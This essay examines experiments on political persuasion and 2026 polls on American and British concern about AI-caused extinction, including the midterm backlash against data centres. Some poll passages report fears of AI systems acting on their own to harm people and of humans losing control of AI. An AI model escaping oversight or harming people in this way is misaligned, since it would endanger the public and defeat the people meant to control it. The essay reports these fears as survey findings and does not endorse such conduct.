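Advertisements for election candidates usually have small effects. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns, mostly Democratic, had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. In elections for offices below president, the average advertisement changed how people said they would vote by 2.3 percentage points in 2018 and 1.2 points in 2020. In the 2020 presidential race, the average was 0.8 points. The campaigns could not withhold disappointing results, so these averages are more trustworthy than most.

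Messages about AI might do better, because most people have heard less about superintelligence than about Donald Trump and have no party position to defend. In Chen and colleagues' study, the teacher's video raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 points. A campaigner can realistically hope for an effect between 1 and 13 points, but that range is too wide to help much with planning.

Some advertisements were about 50% less effective than average and others about 50% more effective, so the choice of advertisement matters. Hewitt and colleagues found that common theories about what makes an advertisement persuasive, such as that it should attack the opponent or provoke anger, were little help in choosing. Features that seemed to work in 2018 often failed in 2020.

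Professionals can't reliably pick the best messages either. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in an experiment with 23,167 people. They then asked 1,524 people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict which messages had worked best. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), these professionals did barely better than chance and no better than members of the public. Those who had more experience or specialised in the issue did no better than the rest.

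Experts did better in other studies. In *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions*, practitioners were better at identifying the most effective interventions, and academics were better at identifying the least effective ones. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, both groups predicted the effects of messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, but all three groups overestimated how well the messages would work. Expertise may therefore help with some kinds of message, but AI campaigners have little reason to assume it helps with theirs, since hardly anyone has tested enough messages about extinction to learn from the results.

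To learn which message changes minds, researchers need to run an experiment rather than ask people which one they prefer. Chen and colleagues note that how persuasive people find a message is rarely correlated with how much it changes minds. This is another reason to be cautious about Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, in which people chose the messages they found most compelling.

### How many people a test needs

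Small effects require large experiments. Suppose half the public supports a law on AI, and a campaign hopes that its video will raise support to 53%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if the video does nothing. When support is near 50%, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

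n = 2 × 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the level of support and d is the rise. The 7.85 comes from the choice of 80% and 5%. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.03, this gives 2 × 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 4,360 people who see the video and another 4,360 who do not.

| Rise in support | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 6 points | 1,090 |
| 3 points | 4,360 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |

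Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Wilson had 25 readers for each text, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 40 points between two texts. With groups of 50, the Observatory could have reliably detected a difference of about 28 points.

Measuring a lasting effect takes even more people. If 56% of a three-point rise lasts five weeks, 1.7 points remain, and detecting that requires about 13,800 people in each group. About a third of Chen and colleagues' participants did not return for the second survey. At that dropout rate, researchers would have to recruit about 21,000 people per group.

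Researchers can run a randomised experiment with fewer participants if they ask everyone the same question at the start and the end, then adjust for the earlier answers. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, this roughly halves the number of participants needed. Asking people before and after is therefore very useful within a randomised experiment, though it is weak evidence without one.

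AI safety groups can afford such experiments. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants from an online panel, or about $1.57 each. At that rate, 8,720 people would cost about $13,700, roughly a ninth of what 80,000 Hours spent on one video. A longer video would cost more to test, because participants expect to be paid for their time.

### From the survey to the street

Experiments pay participants to give a message their attention, but outside an experiment most people never see the message, and many who do will scroll past. Chen and colleagues argue that persuasion requires people to receive a message and then accept it, and that most studies measure only acceptance. They estimate that ordinary campaign methods cost about $100 per voter persuaded, including the cost of getting voters' attention.

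To measure both steps at once, researchers can run a campaign in randomly chosen regions and then survey people in every region. Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw did this in Texas in 2006 with the cooperation of Governor Rick Perry, who was running for re-election. They randomly varied when television advertising began in 18 media markets and how much of it each market received, while pollsters telephoned voters across the state. The heaviest advertising raised Perry's support by about five points, but the effect had almost vanished a week later.

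Such an experiment on AI would be difficult because most residents would never see the campaign. If a video raises support among its viewers by three points but only one resident in ten watches it, support in the region rises by 0.3 points. By the formula above, detecting that rise would take about 436,000 people in each group.

People in the same region share local news and tend to resemble one another, so interviewing 200 people in one city is less informative than interviewing 200 people scattered across the country. Even a slight resemblance can triple the number of interviews needed. To detect a three-point rise, a study would need about 65 regions with the campaign and 65 without, with 200 interviews in each, or about 13,000 people per group. The United States has 210 television markets, so a wealthy organization could attempt this, provided the campaign reached nearly everyone.

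National campaigns can vary the timing instead. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects, and randomly chose which of two weeks the stories would run. Americans posted more about a subject on social media in the weeks when the stories ran. Groups that sponsor videos could choose release dates the same way, though a video keeps attracting viewers after its release, which makes the two weeks harder to compare.

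In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign advertising and personal contact. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found more evidence of persuasion in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where people can't simply follow their party. Opinions about AI may still be open to persuasion in the same way.

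The same research shows how much a campaign can gain from testing. In *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading*, Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a group linked to trade unions, used early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state, choosing voters this way gained 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than choosing them by polls, experience and intuition.

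### What a shared benchmark would contain

A useful benchmark would start with a few fixed questions, each suited to a different goal. Researchers could first, without mentioning AI, ask people to name the country's most important problems. They could then ask for the probability of extinction by a stated date, and for views on a specific law whose drawbacks are described in the question. They could also offer a real petition and count the signatures. Agreement with the CAIS statement would be a poor measure for sympathetic audiences. At Harvard, 93% agreed before the talk, which left little room for an increase.

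Every study would need a randomly chosen control group, a sample that resembles the public, and a second survey after a fixed interval. A five-week interval would allow comparison with Chen and colleagues' results. Each study could also include the same reference message, such as a plain two-minute text on AI risk. Researchers in Ohio and the Netherlands could then each report how much better or worse their video did than that text, even if their audiences began with different opinions.

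The benchmark would also have to include failures. Hewitt and colleagues could calculate reliable averages because they had every experiment on the platform, including those that found no effect. AI safety groups could achieve the same by registering each test in advance and letting someone other than the speaker analyse it. They would also need to repeat tests, because a good result may not last. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reported that one message seemed to make Americans more willing to follow Covid precautions. In a second test about two weeks later, it did no better than a standard public health message. Either the first result was a fluke or people's views had hardened in the meantime.

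Agreeing on what counts as success would be the hardest part. The audience's average estimate rose to 57% after the Harvard talk, further from the 5% median among AI researchers in 2023. MIRI would consider that progress, while a sceptic would say the talk had misinformed people. Both might accept a test of understanding in which participants explain why some experts fear losing control of AI, give the main objection, and estimate what most researchers believe. Neither Wilson's questions nor the Harvard poll could have detected a message that raised people's concern but left them with a false idea of expert opinion.

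## What do people now believe, and what do they do about it?

In September 2026, while warnings from inside AI companies were being widely reported, at least four polls asked Americans how dangerous AI is. Most people said they were worried, but very few chose a candidate because of AI in the November midterm elections.

### The September polls

From 13 to 15 September, the firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news organisation Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These groups total 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Someone can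 be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to happen.

Three days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and want companies to slow AI development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. Interviewers asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% of respondents were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The 73% reported in headlines combines the first two groups.

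People can reasonably say they are "very concerned" even if they think the chance is low, whether they accept the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% or put it at 1%. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Campaigners who warn about losing control of AI are therefore describing the danger that fewer people chose.

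YouGov, the fourth pollster, repeated a question that it has asked since 2023, which makes its results the most useful for measuring change.

### How much depends on the wording

Other polls from 2026 give much lower figures. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. A few months earlier, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that an unspecified "technology" would end the human race.

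| What the poll asked about | Date in 2026 | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | September | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September | At least moderate | 63% |
| The same risk | September | Significant or almost certain | 37% |
| Any technology ending the human race | February to March | Very or somewhat concerned | 41% |
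| Humanity going extinct because of AI | May to June | Likely | 27% |

Differences in question wording probably explain more of the spread than any shift in opinion between spring and September. The top row includes people who are somewhat concerned about something that could happen, while the bottom row includes only those who think it probably will.

The 41% for "a technology" is lower than the 43% who had told YouGov in June 2025 that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. This is odd, because "a technology" includes AI, nuclear weapons and every other technology, so it should worry at least as many people as AI alone. AI researchers made the same kind of mistake in 2023, when they gave extinction a higher probability when the question named a particular cause.

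People also agree with statements that seem to conflict. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, most thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day, while 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence" (Android Central, 2025). At least a tenth of the sample must have given both answers. They may have imagined people using a fairly stupid AI as a weapon, but some probably just agreed with each statement they were shown.

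Support for a halt also depends on the choices a poll offers. Politico offered two, and 48% wanted to pause because AI is already "good enough", while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would evidently prefer something milder if offered it, so MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, cannot count all of Politico's 48% as supporters.

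### The same question since 2023

In an older question, YouGov asks people how concerned they are about the "possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ..." It first put the question to 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and asked another 1,989 that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late-2024 result for the same wording, and YouGov (2025) reports two more.

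| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The last survey had 1,112 participants and a margin of error of about 4 points, so the smaller changes could be chance. Still, concern seems to have fallen after the first year of ChatGPT and then recovered. It was seven points higher in June 2025 than in December 2024, but three points lower than in April 2023, so campaigners and sceptics can each pick a starting date that supports their case.

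YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, the share was 44%, compared with 45% in 2023. Unless moderates became much less worried, more Americans overall were concerned than in 2023.

YouGov recruits from a panel that anyone can join, which can produce misleading results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, recalls a poll from such a panel in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a panel it had recruited at random, the figure was 3%. Roser therefore looked only at surveys with random samples. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. YouGov's trend is probably more reliable than any single figure in it, because the same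 kind of panel answered each time.

### Later polls and other countries

Americans were still uneasy about AI in October. In a poll by AP-NORC, 64% said it was developing too fast (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society, while 2% called it "extremely good". These questions were about AI in general, so the answers do not show whether September's worry about human survival lasted.

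Less evidence comes from outside the United States, and most of it is British. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people in April and found that 41% were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. In September, after a week of warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that concern was rising in Britain too.

Few Britons connect AI with human extinction unless someone brings it up. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), people named, without prompting, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Only 9% named AI, about as many as named natural disasters. Even during the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, when the subject filled British front pages, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that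 18% thought first of humanity's survival when AI came up, while half thought first of everyday life, such as jobs.

### What moved opinion?

The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, blames Americans' negative feelings about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of campaigners. The timing gives this little support. Concern about AI ending the human race rose between March and June 2025, before MIRI's book came out. The scenario *AI 2027* appeared that April and could account for the whole rise, but new AI models also came out in those months. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the CAIS statement and the Bletchley summit.

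Incidents, especially the July break-in at Hugging Face, are a more obvious explanation for 2026. But most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the break-in, so it can hardly have alarmed the whole country at once. It may have influenced opinion later, once journalists and politicians began to cite it.

Far more people saw Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Politico began polling five days later. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long essay calling on American companies to slow down together, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had endorsed it. The poll therefore measured opinion during an unusual week and cannot separate the effect of the resignation from that of the essay. It also has no matching figure from August for comparison.

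Quinnipiac provides a better comparison because it asked one question in both March and September. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good. In September, after the break-in, the resignation and the essay, the figures were 53% and 34%. So the events of the summer don't seem to have changed people's general opinion of AI. They might still have made people more afraid of extinction, since a person can fear a future superintelligence and like the chatbot they use now.

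Opinion was negative well before the summer. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters from late February and early March, 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). The largest recorded change came earlier, when the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. It was 46% when YouGov (2026) asked again around the start of April.

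AI also became much more capable over these years, and more people tried it. In YouGov's earlier polling on threats to humanity, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using a capable system may make the danger easier to believe in, but frequent users also tend to read more about AI, which may also explain the gap. In June 2025, about half of weekly users thought AI's effect on society would be positive. Frequent users seem to consider AI more powerful, for good and ill, than other people do.

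Distrust of technology companies is the hardest explanation to test, because it is always present. In September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, connects anger about AI to older resentment of social media platforms, and thinks executives' own warnings about jobs and other dangers have made it worse (Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). About half the people in Politico's poll thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Many people apparently consider these leaders sincere and still don't trust them. Long-standing distrust can't explain a sudden jump, but it may explain why people are so receptive to bad news about AI.

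All of these explanations could be partly right. To separate them, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question every few days through the summer, much as researchers telephoned Americans just before and after *The Day After* aired.

### Why concern does not become a priority

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, even though only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

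Trippenbach and colleagues, who report these results, conclude that most people see AI as one of several forces that make life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a separate problem. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than others, and people who are worse off also tend to trust institutions less. If the conclusion is right, someone may be angry about AI and still answer "the cost of living" when a pollster asks what matters most. Britain's Office for National Statistics (2026) found that the cost of living was the most common answer in June 2026, chosen by 88% of adults, followed by the health service and the economy.

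In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI, only about 2% both thought it likely and listed AI. The other 4% or so who listed AI were presumably concerned about jobs or something else.

The poll's headline unfairly says that these voters "don't care". A list of two concerns leaves no room for a third, and a person with an unpaid medical bill may still care a great deal about extinction. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and Jain compares it to abortion. Most Americans opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, which protected abortion rights, but polls did not reveal how much this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. Kobe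 Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make AI more salient. If that crisis were extinction, it would be too late, but a smaller disaster might have the same effect.

Pollsters may also create some of the concern by asking about it. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. That same month, Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults and found that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. These results can both be true, since a person may find the idea alarming when a pollster raises it but rarely think about it otherwise.

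Another reason is that voters had no clear way to act on their concern. According to the NBC News survey, they trusted neither party to handle AI adequately. Someone who expects both candidates to handle an issue equally badly has little reason to base their vote on it.

### Did AI matter in the midterms?

After the elections of 3 November, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote. AI came last, at 1%. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, Mills reports, voters named AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

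CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in exit polls called data centres a major factor. This is compatible with the result above, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason. CBS also found large majorities against having a data centre built nearby, including most Republicans.

Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests that affected data centres. They passed 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres and defeated 13 proposals that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review such projects.

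Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats, who won control of Congress. Political groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. One of them, Leading the Future, had started with about $100 million from backers including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman.

These votes are the clearest sign yet that Americans will act against the AI industry, but they are little evidence of what people believe about extinction. Residents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. Some people in Cygnal's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and others feared surveillance. Persily thinks that wider anxiety about AI influenced how people saw the buildings, but warns against dismissing their practical objections as irrational.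 Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, similarly said that voters were not angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt that the world was spinning faster and slipping out of their control.

Campaigners against superintelligence could try to build on this feeling, but a town that blocks a data centre may only move it elsewhere. Mamo, who works with Democrats, opposes a national ban on data centres because some places want the investment.

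### Letters, protests and boycotts

The 38% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned represent about 100 million adults. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. That was one event in one city, and few people can get to San Francisco on a Thursday, but the turnout was still tiny compared with the number of adults who are very concerned. The nuclear freeze movement drew enough protesters to fill the streets of New York.

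There seem to be no national figures for letters or donations prompted by fear of AI. Individual campaigns publish their own counts, such as the 2,000 emails that followed one short video, but these come from people who had already chosen to watch. Trippenbach and colleagues identified two groups in the five countries, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", as more likely than others to take civic action, but this is based on survey answers, and people often tell pollsters they will do more than they actually do. In November 2025, the same researchers concluded that three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement.

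Concern hasn't stopped people from using AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 27% of Americans had never used AI tools, down from 33% a year earlier, and that more were using them to analyse data and make images. Three-quarters said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. In Britain too, almost half of those surveyed by King's College London would rather avoid AI, but 43% expected to use it in future and only 26% did not expect to.

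People can fear extinction from AI and still use chatbots without being hypocrites. Someone who stops using a chatbot loses its help without noticeably changing the chance of extinction. Some of the people who fear extinction most are researchers who use these systems every day. Fear alone is also not enough for a boycott, which would need organisers and a demand that a company could meet.

### A growing partisan divide

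Several polls now show a political gap in concern about AI. Republicans and Democrats used to worry equally, which reassured campaigners, and as recently as October 2025 the research group Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern. In the table, YouGov compares liberals with conservatives, Politico compares people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who voted for Donald Trump, and the other polls compare Democrats with Republicans. The earlier Pew figures come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The figures on "very serious" risks come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a survey conducted from 18 to 21 September.

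| Question | Date | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending the human race (YouGov) | 2023 | 42% | 45% |
| The same question | September 2026 | 61% | 44% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| The same question | June 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico) | September 2026 | 70% | 60% |

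The gap opened because people on the left became more worried. Conservatives' concern about AI ending the human race fell by one point, a change too small to be meaningful in a survey of this size. So there is no sign that warnings have alienated conservatives, although they seem to have persuaded few new ones. The gap in Pew's data had appeared by June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so neither event can have started it.

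People often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust, and they may be doing so with AI. Trump has made AI development a priority and dismissed warnings about extinction, while Bernie Sanders has promoted them. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to rival AI camps have polarised the field. Liberals may also dislike an industry whose leaders seem close to Trump. No poll has tested these explanations against each other.

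The partisan divide is still much smaller than the one over climate change, and its size depends on the question. Equal shares of Trump and Harris voters told Politico that it was "almost certain" AI could destroy humanity. Both groups preferred a pause to carrying on, Trump voters by 44% to 40% and Harris voters by 58% to 28%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI. Persily saw hardly any difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the votes on data centres. Prominent people from both sides, including Steve Bannon and Sanders, have backed some of the same demands.

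Campaigners still have good reason to worry about AI risk becoming a liberal cause. Explaining it better could then divide people further, as may have happened with climate change. A law that depends on one party's support may also last only until that party loses an election, as President Biden's executive order on AI did.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Police arrested a man after a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Substack blog under the suspect's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some in the industry, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the attack on the inflammatory language of "doomers".

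They argue that if a writer tells millions of people that a handful of executives are about to kill everyone on Earth, one reader may decide that violence is self-defence, even if the writer never suggests it. The usual finding that messages have small average effects doesn't refute this argument, because a warning could leave almost everybody peaceful and still push one unstable person towards an attack.

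Besides condemning the attack, campaigners can point out that climate warnings brought little violence. The same seems true of AI warnings. In the September polls, 17% of Americans, or about 45 million adults, were "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, and nearly all of them have harmed nobody. The belief is therefore a very poor predictor of violence, though it could still have contributed to this attack.

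Lehane's argument would also condemn too much. It would apply to Altman, the head of OpenAI, who gave the same basic warning when he signed the 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. If frightening claims are wrong whenever they might provoke someone, nobody could rightly warn the public about a lethal product. OpenAI also has an interest in discrediting people who want to restrict its business. None of this excuses careless language. A speaker can say that superintelligence might kill everyone without calling named engineers murderers, and can explain why an attack on one executive would not stop other companies from building it.

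A trial may establish what the arrested man believed and whether he threw the bottle, but it is unlikely to show what he would have done if he had never heard of the book.
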